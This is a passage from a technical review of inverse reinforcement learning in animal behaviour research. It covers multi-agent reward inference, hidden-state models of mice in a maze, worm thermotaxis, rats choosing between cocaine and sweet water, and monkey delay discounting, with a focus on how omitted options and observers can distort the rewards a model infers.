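An extra option, looking at the partner, may explain the errors better than a lower β. According to the researchers, almost all the errors came from looking up and away from the screen, and a partner gives a monkey something to look at. The actors failed 71% of the trials that gave juice only to the partner and 85% of those that gave it to nobody. With the bottle, they failed at most 31% of these two kinds of trial on average, if all four outcomes were equally common. If the only options are finishing the trial and looking away, a lower β can raise the failure rate towards 50% but not past it, whereas an attractive alternative can raise it above 50%. The argument is weaker if looking in each direction counts as a separate option, because a very low β would then make looking away more likely than finishing.

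### Inferring rewards for several animals at once

A partner that acts raises a further difficulty, because each animal's best choice depends on what the other will do. Multi-agent IRL models this as a Markov game, an extension of the Markov decision process in which each animal has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on all their actions.

Suppose a mouse gets water worth 4 if it and its partner go to the same side of a box. They choose at the same moment, and the mouse expects its partner to go left 75% of the time. Going left is then worth 3 on average and going right is worth 1, so at β = 1 the mouse goes left 88% of the time. A researcher who ignores the partner would infer that left is worth 2 more than right. If the partner starts going right 75% of the time, and the mouse learns this, the mouse will go left only 12% of the time, but the researcher's model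 will still predict 88%.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) proved in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, single-animal IRL applied to one player can at best recover the reward for each action averaged over the other player's actions. Modelling both players does not fully solve the problem, because each reward depends on a combination of actions, while the data show only how often each player chooses each of its own actions.

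In one example, two hunters can each pursue a stag or a hare. If both always choose the stag, the researcher learns only that neither would gain by switching alone. The hunters' rewards when one or both choose the hare could be almost anything, including values that would make this a different game. The researcher can learn more if the choices are noisy. In the example, the hunters have the same rewards but different, known amounts of noise, and choose the stag 78% and 89% of the time. From this, the researcher can work out that the stag is better by about 3 if the other hunter chooses the stag, and the hare is better by about 1 if the other chooses the hare, but not what the four separate rewards are.

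Observing an agent with different partners can provide some of the missing information. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that an agent's total reward is its own reward plus a fixed weight, λ, times the average reward of the others. The weight is positive if the agent wants the others to do well and negative if it wants them to do badly. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two different groups is enough to determine λ exactly, and the agent's own rewards up to a constant, if the groups differ enough in how they change the consequences of the agent's actions. The proof also assumes that β is known and that every agent responds correctly to the others.

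In a test of this idea on three simulated chefs who worked in pairs, the error in the estimated λ was 0.008 with data from all three pairings, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of data from a single pairing, it was 0.076, and the error in the chefs' own rewards rose from 0.016 to 0.225. The macaques do not fit this model, because their λ would have to be positive when they got no juice and negative when they did, and would also have to vary with the partner.

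### How MA-UITD works

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a multi-agent method for recordings of animals, where the researcher cannot run further trials to test a guess. The method handles continuous movement and does not need a model of how actions change the state.

The value of an action depends on what the other animals do at the same time, which the animal cannot yet know. The method therefore averages over its beliefs about them:

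Q̄(s,a) = E[Q(s,a,b)]

Here a is the animal's own action and b the actions of the others. The softmax rule then turns Q̄ into choice probabilities. In the two-mouse example, Q̄ is 3 for left and 1 for right. Zhang and colleagues compute the average from the others' recorded actions because they assume that the animals' beliefs are accurate.

Each animal has its own reward function, which assigns a value to the state it arrives in, including the positions of the other animals. A neural network describes each state by a list of features, using the same features for every animal, and each animal has its own weights on them. For every action, the method estimates the discounted future total of each feature. The action's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by the animal's weight for that feature.

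The fitting alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the values so that the animal's actual movement scores higher than movements sampled from other moments. The second makes the estimates consistent over time, so that the feature total predicted from the current state equals the next state's features plus the discounted total predicted from that next state.

In three simulated games with a fixed list of actions, the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at between 0.56 and 0.94. The method did better than two others, including the one in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025). With continuous movement, which is closer to the animal data, the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.83. The lowest was for a player trying to keep another away from a target.

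Zhang and colleagues claim only that their inferred rewards are compatible with the behaviour, meaning that the rewards make the animal's real actions more likely than the alternatives, given its assumed beliefs. They cite Freihaut and Ramponi's result that the data do not determine a unique set of rewards. In the two-mouse example, a reward of 4 for meeting on either side fits the first mouse's choices, but so does a reward of 3 for the left and 1 for the right, with none for meeting the partner.

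### Leaders and followers

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to five pairs of mice from an experiment described in *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*. Both mice had to go to the same reward zone to earn a reward. With training, one mouse in each pair became a leader and the other a follower. To limit the possible explanations, the researchers let the inferred reward depend only on a mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them.

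In the pair that Zhang and colleagues show in detail, the leader's inferred reward depended mainly on where it was in the arena, while the follower's depended more on being close to its partner. Across the five pairs, followers valued closeness more than leaders did at one short distance (p = 0.026). Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaders head for places, while followers are motivated to stay near the leader.

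The difference might instead reflect strategy. If both mice want only the reward, and the leader picks a zone and the follower goes there too, closeness would be useful to the follower without being pleasant in itself. The model has no separate term for earning the reward. It adds contributions from the two positions and the distance, and such a sum cannot in general represent a reward for both mice being in the same zone. Some of the reward's value could therefore appear as a liking for closeness, especially in the follower. Interfering with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, impaired cooperation most when it was done in followers. This supports a difference between the roles, but not necessarily in what the mice want.

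Pairing each mouse with several partners, as Villin and Dimitrakakis propose, could help show why it follows a partner. A mouse that enjoys closeness should stay near any partner, while one that follows only to earn the reward should stop following a partner that never goes to the right zone.

### Could the method handle a passive observer?

A passive observer takes no action that affects the task. If a researcher includes it in MA-UITD as another agent, its only action is to do nothing, so averaging over its actions has no effect. Its own reward cannot be inferred either, because a choice set with one option is consistent with every reward function. The multi-agent part of the method therefore does not help. The method could still represent an audience effect, because the state can include the observer's location and the reward can depend on the state. Ordinary single-animal IRL could do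 the same if its states included the observer.

Either method would need recordings both with and without the observer. Zhang and colleagues warn that their estimates are unreliable for states the animals rarely visited, and an animal that is always watched never visits an unwatched state. MA-UITD also assigns reward to the state an animal reaches rather than to its action, so the state would have to include whether the animal had persisted, and the positions of two mice do not include that.

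The other three routes are harder to represent. MA-UITD uses one fixed noise setting, so a change in β would appear as a change in reward. If persisting is worth +1 and an observer raises β from 1 to 2, persistence rises from 73% to 88%, and the observer appears to add 1 to the reward. If persisting is worth −1, persistence falls from 27% to 12%, and the same observer appears to subtract 1. An apparent social reward that changes sign between an easy task and a hard one may therefore be a change in β.

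An animal's false beliefs about consequences can distort the inferred reward. A subordinate monkey may expect a dominant one to take its food even if a barrier prevents this. Suppose the food is worth 3, the effort costs 1, and the monkey thinks it has a 50% chance of losing the food. It then values persisting at 0.5 and persists 62% of the time, instead of the 88% expected if it knew the food was safe. The recordings show a rival that never takes anything, so fitting a model that assumes accurate beliefs would suggest that the monkey cares less about the food or dislikes being watched.

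The method can also include actions that an observer has made impossible among the animal's alternatives. It draws these alternatives from the animal's movements at any point in the recordings, without checking whether they were possible at that moment. If a mouse's partner is standing in its way, the model can treat a step through the partner as an option that the mouse turned down, which could make the mouse seem to prefer staying where it is.

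Replacing one passive observer with another would not meet the conditions of Villin and Dimitrakakis's theorem, because neither observer changes the consequences of the animal's actions. *A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies* compares simulated pairs of agents that receive information about their partners with pairs that do not. But those partners act, unlike a passive observer, and the researchers set the rewards instead of inferring them.

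If the observer changes only the reward for persisting, and the record shows when the observer was present, a researcher can measure the effect without a multi-agent model. In the worked example, the log-odds of persisting are +2 with an observer and −1 without one, so the observer adds 3. But this measures only the effect on persisting relative to quitting. If the observer's presence makes both options more pleasant by the same amount, the animal's choices in the task stay the same, and the researcher will not detect the benefit unless the animal can also choose whether the observer is present.

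## What published reward models of animals include and leave out

Unlike MA-UITD, most published reward models of animals describe one animal at a time and ignore any people or other animals nearby. More of these models include exits, largely because several research groups have used the same recordings of mice that could leave a maze and go home.

### A maze with a way home

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled two groups of ten mice that Rosenberg and colleagues had recorded in a dark maze for seven hours. The maze has 127 locations, arranged as a branching tree, with a home port at the entrance. One group was short of water and could drink at the end of one branch, while the other was not and had no water port. At each location, a mouse could stay, go left, go right or reverse.

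Their method lets the reward change during a visit to the maze:

r_t(s) = Σ α_{k,t} u_k(s)

Each map u_k assigns a number to every location s, and its weight α_{k,t} changes gradually from one second to the next. The soft Bellman equations then turn the reward into choices. For the thirsty mice, two maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at home. The water port was more rewarding at the start of a visit, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which had positive rewards at many locations and a very low reward at the home port.

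This model includes home as a location and staying still as an action, so a simulated mouse can stop seeking water much as a real one can in the maze. The model can therefore account for a mouse's departure without treating it as noise or inflating the reward for water to make up for a missing exit. The value of home still combines everything a mouse might do there, such as resting or eating, but a researcher who wants to know when mice leave the maze needs only the total.

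The model's states include the mouse's location but not whether the water port is ready, so a change in the port would appear as a change in what the mouse wants. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the reward for water fell because of satiation and fatigue, but six seconds is very little time for either. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, used the same recordings and report that a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. The shortest route from the entrance to the port takes six steps, so a mouse that moved one step per second would reach the port at about the time home became more rewarding. After drinking, it would have a good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty, because the port would give no more water for 90 seconds. This explanation is original to this report, and satiation may also have contributed.

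The choice of data may also have excluded some early departures. Each mouse made over 100 visits, so the thirsty group made more than 1,000, but the analysis used only 200. An algorithm selected visits that resembled each other, partly to give them a similar time course. A visit in which a mouse turned back at the second junction could easily have failed to match the others. The fitted reward therefore describes a common kind of visit, not how often the mice gave up on the way to the water.

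### The same mice without a home map

Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed the data from the ten thirsty mice, fitting each mouse separately. Their method, dDIRL, replaces the gradually changing weights with a few hidden states, each with a fixed reward map. The probability of switching to another state depends only on the current one.

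Three states were usually enough. Every mouse had a water-seeking state, which it was in about 30–40% of the time. Jha and colleagues describe the other two as forms of exploration. Five mice used all three states about equally, while the other five mainly used the water-seeking state and one exploration state.

This description doesn't include the home map from the earlier study, although the mice and the maze are the same. This is possibly because the earlier analysis selected similar visits that began at the home port, while the later one used nearly all of each mouse's record after the first 20 minutes. Another possible reason is that the records omit time at home. Seven hours minus 20 minutes is 24,000 seconds, but the records contain an average of about 15,000 seconds per mouse, and as few as 6,600. The mice probably spent much of the remaining time outside the maze. If so, the fitted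 rewards describe what a mouse wanted while inside the maze and leave out how much it wanted to be in the maze at all.

The hidden states also change quickly. In one mouse, the water-seeking state had a 93% chance of continuing from each second to the next, which implies an average duration of 1/0.07, or about 14 seconds. Thirst is unlikely to come and go that fast, so the state more plausibly represents where the mouse is currently heading, which depends on what it expects to find there as well as on what it wants.

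Both methods calculate the value of an action as though the current reward will last forever. But an animal that expects to change its mind should discount distant rewards more heavily, just as it would if a rival might take the food. Suppose a mouse is six steps from water, γ is 0.9, and there is a 7% chance at each step that the water will stop being worth the trip. By this report's own calculation, the mouse should value the water at 0.93⁶, or 65%, of the value the model calculates. A researcher who ignores that chance will infer a reward for water that is 35% too low.

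### What a hidden state can stand for

A researcher never observes a hidden state directly. The computer infers it from the animal's actions, using a rule that Sheng and colleagues write in this form:

P(k|s,a) = f_k π_k(a|s) / Σ f_j π_j(a|s)

Here f_k is the weight given to state k, and π_k(a|s) is the probability of the action in that state. Suppose a mouse heads for water 88% of the time in one state and 12% of the time in the other, and otherwise heads home. The two states start with equal weights. If the mouse heads home, the probability that it is in the second state rises from 50% to 88%. If it heads home again at the next opportunity, and the state has not changed, the probability rises to 98%. The calculation does not take into account why the mouse headed home.

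In the invented example below, a drink is worth 4 to a mouse, home is worth 2 and β is 1, so the mouse heads for water 88% of the time. Something then changes, and the last column shows what would happen if the experimenter also doubled the size of the drinks, making each worth 8 to a thirsty mouse.

| What changes | Value of heading for water | Value of heading home | Heads for water | Heads for water if drinks are doubled |
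|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse has drunk enough | 0 | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| The port runs dry | 0 | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| A person enters and the mouse wants to hide | 4 | 6 | 12% | 88% |
| A door opens from home to a better nest | 4 | 6 | 12% | 88% |

Only the first row describes a loss of interest in water. The second describes a change in the task, the third an audience effect, and the fourth an exit missing from the model. A model with two hidden states fits all four equally well because the mouse's choices change in exactly the same way in each.

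*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) applies another hidden-state method to the maze recordings and calls one of the states "tired", a label that implies a cause before others have been ruled out. In that state, a mouse goes from the water port to the entrance and stays there. The paper's explanation is that thirsty mice gradually return to the entrance once they have had enough water. That is reasonable, but a mouse could also make this journey because the port was dry or because something in the room disturbed it. The darkness would have made a person in the room harder to see, but would not have hidden their scent.

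Hidden states can still reduce the error caused by an omission. In the earlier example of an observer who was present half the time, a model with a single reward estimated the reward for persisting at +0.30. If the observer came and went in long blocks, a model with two hidden states could recover both true values, −1 without the observer and +2 with one, though the researcher might attribute them to two moods in the animal instead of the observer's presence. If the observer came and went every few seconds, each block would contain too few choices for the model to separate the two values reliably.

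### Why a better fit does not identify the cause

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a method in which both the reward and the animal's choices can depend on the animal's recent past. SWIRL outperformed models without this history dependence on simulated and real animal data. Sheng and colleagues report that it identified water, home and exploration modes in the maze, and that the chance of switching between modes can depend on the mouse's location.

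This could help with the water port, because SWIRL can learn that mice tend to leave the water mode after visiting the port, as they should if it has just run dry. But its explicit memory has to be short. With 127 locations, keeping track of two at a time already requires 127², or 16,129, combinations, so storing a 90-second history this way is impractical. The model has to rely on the switch of mode instead, which still doesn't distinguish whether the port is dry or the mouse is no longer thirsty.

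Sheng and colleagues replaced the fixed memory with a small neural network that summarises everything the mouse has done so far. Their method, PRISM, had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on test data from the maze, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL (closer to zero is better). If they use natural logarithms and count each decision once, PRISM typically assigned a probability of about 52% to the mouse's actual choice, and SWIRL about 48%.

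The score kept improving as the researchers added hidden states:

| Number of hidden states | Test score | Typical probability of the mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

The researchers used three states in their main analysis, partly because the gains shrank after four and partly to allow comparison with SWIRL. They warn that too many states divide the behaviour into fragments that nobody can name. The table therefore does not show how many motives the mice had. A fourth state might improve the score because the mice had a fourth motive, or because the extra state captured the 90-second wait, differences between mice or a disturbance during the night.

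The test score may also overstate how well the model predicts choices. The network receives the mouse's location and action together, so its weights for the hidden states at each step can already reflect the action taken then. If the score uses those weights, it partly measures how well the model fits a choice it has already been given. Suppose a mouse chooses between water and home at random, and the model has two hidden states, one that gives water a probability of 88% and one that gives home 88%. A network that already has the action can always select the matching state and score as though it had given every choice a probability of 88%, when a forecast made without the action should be 50%. PRISM penalises rapid switching between states in the maze analysis, which should limit this advantage but might not remove it.

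Sheng and colleagues also tested PRISM on a simulated animal that gives up. It tries to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid, and each barrier it meets increases a hidden "frustration" count. The probability of giving up is 15% when the count is one, 30% when it is two, and at most 90%. After giving up, the animal heads for the opposite corner. The researchers know that this change reflects a second reward function because they programmed it that way, but the same behaviour could come from an animal with constant preferences that becomes less confident of getting through.

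PRISM followed the switches well but recovered the rewards less accurately. Even with the correct number of hidden states, its average error in the values of the grid squares was 5.60 for giving up, compared with 2.40 for the original goal. A method with only one fixed reward was slightly better on the goal, with an error of 2.06, but worse on giving up, with an error of 6.74.

### Worms and the options hidden in their movement

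A model can have a choice set even if nobody lists the actions. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that remembers the temperature at which it grew up. They raised worms at 20°C, with or without food, and tracked them for an hour on agar that was warmer at one end. In their model, a worm's state was the temperature and its rate of change, because a worm cannot know its position on the plate.

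Instead of choosing an action, a worm in this model moves to a new state with probability

π(s′|s) ∝ P(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

P describes "passive" movement, in which the worm keeps going in roughly the same direction with some random variation, and v is the value of the new state. If P assigns a movement zero probability, the modelled worm never makes it, whatever the value of v. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) uses the same kind of model and states this rule. Errors in P also affect the inferred values. If worms with no preference for a state would enter it twice as often as P predicts, the model overestimates the state's value by ln 2, or about 0.69.

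Fed worms valued 20°C and a steady temperature most. They used two strategies, moving towards 20°C and following a line of constant temperature. Starved worms avoided 20°C and seemed to respond only to the temperature itself, not its rate of change.

The model does not distinguish resting from crawling along a line of constant temperature, because the worm experiences a steady temperature in both cases. It also failed to capture sharp turns, which worms use to change direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that the worms spent far more time on long runs, so the data contained relatively few moments of turning.

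The model may also have assumed an option that the plate ruled out. Two of the three temperature ranges were 14–20°C and 20–26°C. If these ranges ended at the edge of the agar, a worm at 20°C could not go any further, but the model's passive movement still gave it some chance of doing so. The inferred reward could then reflect the barrier rather than a preference for 20°C. The barrier cannot explain the main result, because fed worms also gathered near 20°C when the range was 17–23°C, where they could have moved past it in either direction.

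Each plate held 80 to 150 worms, and the researchers considered the worms' influence on each other negligible because they seldom touched. Worms can also affect each other through chemical signals, and fed worms gathered at the temperature to which the model assigned the highest reward, so some of that reward could reflect the presence of other worms. But all the worms started together in the middle of the plate, and on the coolest plate they moved from the middle, at 17°C, to the 20°C end, which attraction to other worms would not by itself explain. Leaving the other worms out of the model probably had little effect on the estimated preferred temperature, though it might have affected the estimated strength of the preference.

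### Rewards compared with dopamine

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined mice that moved freely around an arena with no explicit reward. Software had divided the video recordings into short units of behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, and the model used ten of these units. The state was the current unit and the action was the next one, so the model inferred rewards for changes from one kind of behaviour to another. Resting could appear only if one of the ten units represented it, and leaving was not among the actions.

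Unlike the others, this study has a measurement to compare with the inferred rewards, the recorded level of dopamine (a chemical involved in reward learning) in part of each mouse's brain. Dopamine varied even when a mouse made the same change of behaviour, so Wu and colleagues inferred a range of possible rewards for each change instead of a single number. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, which in a linear relationship accounts for about 9% of the variation.

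A model that allows a range of rewards can represent the effect of something it omits as randomness. For example, a change from sniffing to grooming might be worth +2 when a person is in the room and −1 when nobody is, with each happening half the time. A model without the person could represent the reward as random, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, although it is completely predictable from whether a person is present. Comparing the modelled reward with the mouse's dopamine might not reveal the mistake, because the person could change the dopamine as well. Wu and colleagues claim only that their reward is compatible with the behaviour and their assumptions, not that it is the one true reward.

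A related method, from *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), learns a set of "motifs" from an animal's movements and describes the animal's reward as a mixture of them that can vary over time. Grooming one side of the body, for example, might combine a grooming motif with a turning one. The mixture can follow a gradual change without splitting it into separate hidden states, but its weights can follow an unrecorded influence just as easily, so the animal's reward may seem to drift when someone slowly approaches the cage.

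### A reward defined by an ideal

In *Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology*, Weisenthal, Eckard and colleagues (2024) studied mice that had breathed fine iron particles. After each food pellet, a mouse had to wait 60 seconds before another lever press would produce food, so a 30-minute session could yield up to 30 pellets. The researchers divided each 60-second wait into 12 five-second periods and counted the presses in each period.

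They defined the reward as a penalty for deviating from an ideal pattern, which was a single press in the first five seconds and none afterwards. With A as the observed pattern and A* as the ideal, the reward is

R = −θ ‖(A − A*) ⊙ (60 − M)‖²

M contains the midpoint of each period, so a misplaced press counts for more early in the interval. The formula multiplies each difference by its weight, squares the result and adds it to the others. The number θ has one value for the exposed mice and another for the unexposed mice, and the two must add up to 1. The researchers chose the values that made the rewards of all the mice as similar as possible. The exposed group's θ was 0.435, which the researchers interpret as a greater tolerance for departing from the ideal.

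This estimate is closer to a description of how the mice behaved than to a reward in the sense used in the rest of IRL. A mouse that maximised R would follow the ideal pattern exactly, whether θ was 0.1 or 0.9, so the reward function does not explain why the mice departed from that pattern. Since the average rewards of the two groups are about equal at 0.435, the squared distance from the ideal must have been about 0.565/0.435 = 1.3 times as large in the exposed mice.

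The definition also does not distinguish declining to work from other deviations. By this report's calculation, a mouse that gives up on the food and never presses the lever deviates by one press in the first period, for a penalty of θ × 57.5². A mouse that makes one unnecessary press in that period, pressing twice instead of once, gets the same penalty. Weisenthal and colleagues say that mice could skip intervals, mostly early in training, and treat this as noise. They suggest leaving out the early sessions or using a measure less sensitive to outliers, but either remedy would discard or reduce the evidence about when mice chose not to work.

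Comparing groups makes some omissions less serious. Researchers assign mice to exposure at random in experiments of this kind, so a person should be in the room equally often for both groups and would not create a difference between them. Skipping is harder to dismiss, because iron could have changed how often the mice skipped. However, the exposed mice pressed more overall, which suggests that skipping was not the main reason for the result.

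### When the animal is wrong about the world

Most of these models assume that the animal knows how its actions affect what happens next. Inverse rational control relaxes that assumption. Ashwood and colleagues describe how Kwon and colleagues used it to infer both what an animal finds rewarding and how its beliefs change. The method models the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the animal acts on a belief about a state it cannot fully observe.

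Catching virtual fireflies is a natural test of whether a model can infer an animal's beliefs. A monkey steers towards a target that flashes and disappears, and must stop close to where the target was. If the target is 4 metres away and the monkey thinks it is moving 25% faster than it is, it will stop after 3.2 metres. A model that assumes the monkey's beliefs are accurate has to attribute the 0.8-metre shortfall to noise or a dislike of travelling, but a model that infers beliefs can identify the error in the monkey's sense of speed.

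Giving up can also be mistaken for a false belief. If a monkey with a perfect sense of speed abandons 10% of trials at the starting point and travels the full 4 metres to the target in the rest, its average distance is 3.6 metres. A researcher who counts every stop as an attempt to reach the target, and fits only the average, would conclude that the monkey overestimates its speed by 11%. The individual trials would make the mistake obvious, since none ends near 3.6 metres. The mistake would be harder to recognise if the monkey sometimes gave up halfway.

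### Which comparisons exist

The table lists how each model represents leaving and resting, and the main alternatives the researchers tested. None of these models includes other animals or people.

| Study | States and actions | Leaving or resting | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Temperature and its rate of change; movement to a new state | Resting looks like steady temperature | With and without the rate of change |
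| Ashwood and colleagues | Maze location; stay, left, right, reverse | Home is a location; staying is an action | Fixed and changing rewards; number of maps |
| Jha and colleagues | As above, with hidden states | Staying is an action; time at home may be missing | One to four hidden states |
| Ke and colleagues | Maze location and recent history | One mode leads home | With and without history |
| Wu and colleagues | Present and next unit of behaviour | Resting only if it is one of the ten units | Single rewards and ranges of rewards |
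| Weisenthal and colleagues | Exposure to iron; pattern of lever presses | Skipping counts as deviation | Reward method and a standard comparison of averages |

No published study appears to have fitted a reward model to the same animal data with and without an exit, or with and without an observer. The closest comparison in form is for worms, where Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the rate of temperature change from the state and found that the smaller model predicted the fed worms' movements significantly less well (p = 0.0002). A researcher could make a similar comparison for an exit by removing home from the model of the maze recordings and fitting the rewards again. A comparison for an observer would need a record of who was in the room.

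## How to find an omission and correct for it

An experimenter can refit old recordings with a different model. They can also change the animal's real options, by adding one or making an existing one easier or harder to take, and check whether the animal then behaves as the previously inferred reward predicts.

### Offering rats an alternative to cocaine

Most laboratory studies of drug-taking let an animal either take the drug or not, according to the review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice of two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day, a rat sampled each lever twice and then chose between them eight times, with ten minutes between trials.

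For 30 of the rats, the second lever did nothing, and by day 11 they reliably preferred the cocaine lever. For another 43, the second lever gave sweet water. These rats preferred the sweet water from the second day and chose cocaine about 16% of the time. The researchers then took 24 rats that had settled on the cocaine lever and made their second lever give sweet water. Ten days later, only two still preferred cocaine.

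The choices before the switch show that these rats valued cocaine more than a lever that did nothing, but they contain no information about sweet water. A researcher who assigned sweet water the same value as that lever would have predicted that the rats would keep choosing cocaine. At β = 1, the later choices imply that sweet water was worth ln(84.4/15.6) = 1.69 more than cocaine.

Measuring each reward separately beforehand would not have helped much. Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, raised the number of presses needed for each successive reward and recorded the most a rat would make, its breakpoint. In 29 rats, the average breakpoint was twice as high for cocaine as for sweet water, but only five rats preferred cocaine when they could choose between the two. In another group of 12, the breakpoints were 65 presses for cocaine and 32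 for sweet water. Those rats would have chosen cocaine 67% of the time if they had divided their choices in proportion to the breakpoints, but they chose it only 10% of the time.

The breakpoint was misleading partly because cocaine is a stimulant, and doses taken close together made the rats press more. When Cantin and colleagues added a ten-minute pause after each reward, the breakpoint for cocaine fell to about the same level as that for sweet water. Such similar breakpoints would predict indifference, but these rats also strongly preferred sweet water, possibly because a breakpoint describes the last reward a rat will work for, when it may already have drunk a lot, whereas choosing between two levers is a direct comparison of the rewards.

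The researchers also kept cocaine at two presses and raised the number required for sweet water until the rats chose each equally often. This happened at 16 to 17 presses, about eight times the number for cocaine. If every press is equally unpleasant, sweet water was worth 14 or 15 more presses to the rats than cocaine. The same method could measure how much an animal values an exit.

However, the effort of pressing may not simply subtract from a reward's value. When Lenoir and colleagues raised the number of presses required for each reward from two to eight, the preference for sweet water grew. Simple subtraction predicts no change, because the added effort was the same for both rewards. A single reward function fitted to all the rats would also describe a minority of them badly. Cantin and colleagues reviewed five years of experiments and found that up to 15% of the rats with the heaviest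 past use still preferred cocaine.

Rats may also choose company over drugs. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) describes an experiment by Marco Venniro and colleagues in which one lever delivered a drug and another opened a door to a second rat. The rats chose the door more than 90% of the time. According to *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), this preference held for both sexes and across different drugs, doses and housing conditions, but was weaker when the rats had to wait for company or were punished for choosing it.

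Adding the door also changed the rats' later behaviour. Rats that had lost access to methamphetamine pressed more for it after 15 and 45 days than on the first day. Among females, for example, the average rose from about 25 presses to 38. Rats that had given up the drug for company showed no reliable increase. The door therefore did more than reveal a fixed preference, and a model with one permanent reward for the drug could not describe both groups.

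### Time that the animal does not count

Monkeys in the laboratory often choose a small drink now over a larger one a few seconds later. Researchers usually describe this with a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward r after a delay of D seconds has the value

v = r/(1 + kD)

A larger k means more impatience. Experimenters usually add a pause after the small drink so that every trial lasts equally long and monkeys can't reach the next trial sooner by choosing it. Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, questioned whether monkeys take this pause into account.

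If they don't, a monkey trying to get as much juice per second as possible will look impatient. Suppose that, apart from the delay before the reward, it counts only c seconds of each trial. It then values an option at r/(c + D), which is the same as r/(1 + D/c) divided by c. The constant c in front only changes the scale, so under the softmax rule this monkey's choices are identical to those of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/c. (This derivation is original.)

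*Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015) reports values of k between 0.38 and 0.77 per second for four rhesus macaques. By the formula above, these monkeys counted between 1.3 and 2.6 seconds per trial besides the delay before the reward. One second of this was the interval between trials, which leaves 0.3 to 1.6 seconds for a pause that actually averaged about 3 seconds. The 2013 experiment showed the same kind of error more directly. According to *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, Blanchard and colleagues fitted a model of a monkey that maximises its rate of reward, and the fitted estimates of the pause were too short for pauses of up to 10 seconds.

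Showing monkeys the pause after each reward makes them more patient. *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys* (2010) used a shrinking bar to show two monkeys the delay before the reward. With the pause hidden, their discount rates (k) were 0.48 and 0.22. When the bar also showed the pause, k fell to 0.11, and when the monkeys had to keep looking at the bar, it fell to 0.04. The extra information made no difference at first, when blocks with and without it alternated. Behaviour changed only when the monkeys had whole sessions with it, so an animal may not use information on the screen straight away.

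Blanchard and Hayden then tested whether k predicted behaviour in another task. The same four monkeys could stay in a "patch", where each short wait brought a smaller drink than the last, or leave and wait 5 to 13 seconds for the drinks to return to full size. An impatient monkey should put off leaving. The monkeys left much earlier than their k values predicted, by 0.67 to 1.07 on a standardised scale. A rule that maximised juice per second, with no parameters fitted to the monkeys, was off by no more than 0.19. A monkey's impatience on a given day in the first task also did not predict how long it stayed in a patch in the second.

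Neglected pauses do not explain impatience in every species. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, eight rats left a patch about 1.4 harvests earlier when the pause after each reward was 12 seconds instead of 3. They took the longer pause into account but still stayed too long by a similar amount in both conditions. It is also unclear why the monkeys made their error. They may never have learned how long the pauses were, or, as *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes, they may time events less carefully when they cannot influence the outcome.

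### Listing more options in the model

A researcher can enlarge the choice set without a new experiment. If a session was filmed, they could code resting, looking away and leaving as separate actions and estimate a reward for each. This requires recordings of what the animal did when it was not working, and enough examples of each action.

If the animal never takes one of the added options, the effect depends on how the researcher treats that option's reward. In a single choice, letting the reward take any value does no harm, because the fit lowers it until the model predicts that the animal will almost never choose the option. Fixing the reward at zero distorts the estimates, as with the restrained animal that seemed to love its task. But letting the reward vary does not remove the basic ambiguity, because the data still leave one number undetermined for every state.

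Splitting one exit into several can also inflate the inferred value of staying. Suppose a mouse stays 95% of the time and leaving is worth 0. If the researcher lists one exit, staying must be worth ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the researcher lists turning back, climbing out and lying down as three exits, each worth 0, staying must be worth ln(0.95 × 3/0.05) = 4.04. The estimate rises even though the mouse's behaviour is the same, because the softmax rule gives three listed exits three times the weight of one. Freedman and colleagues' simulations showed that adding an option the animal lacks while overlooking a real one is even worse.

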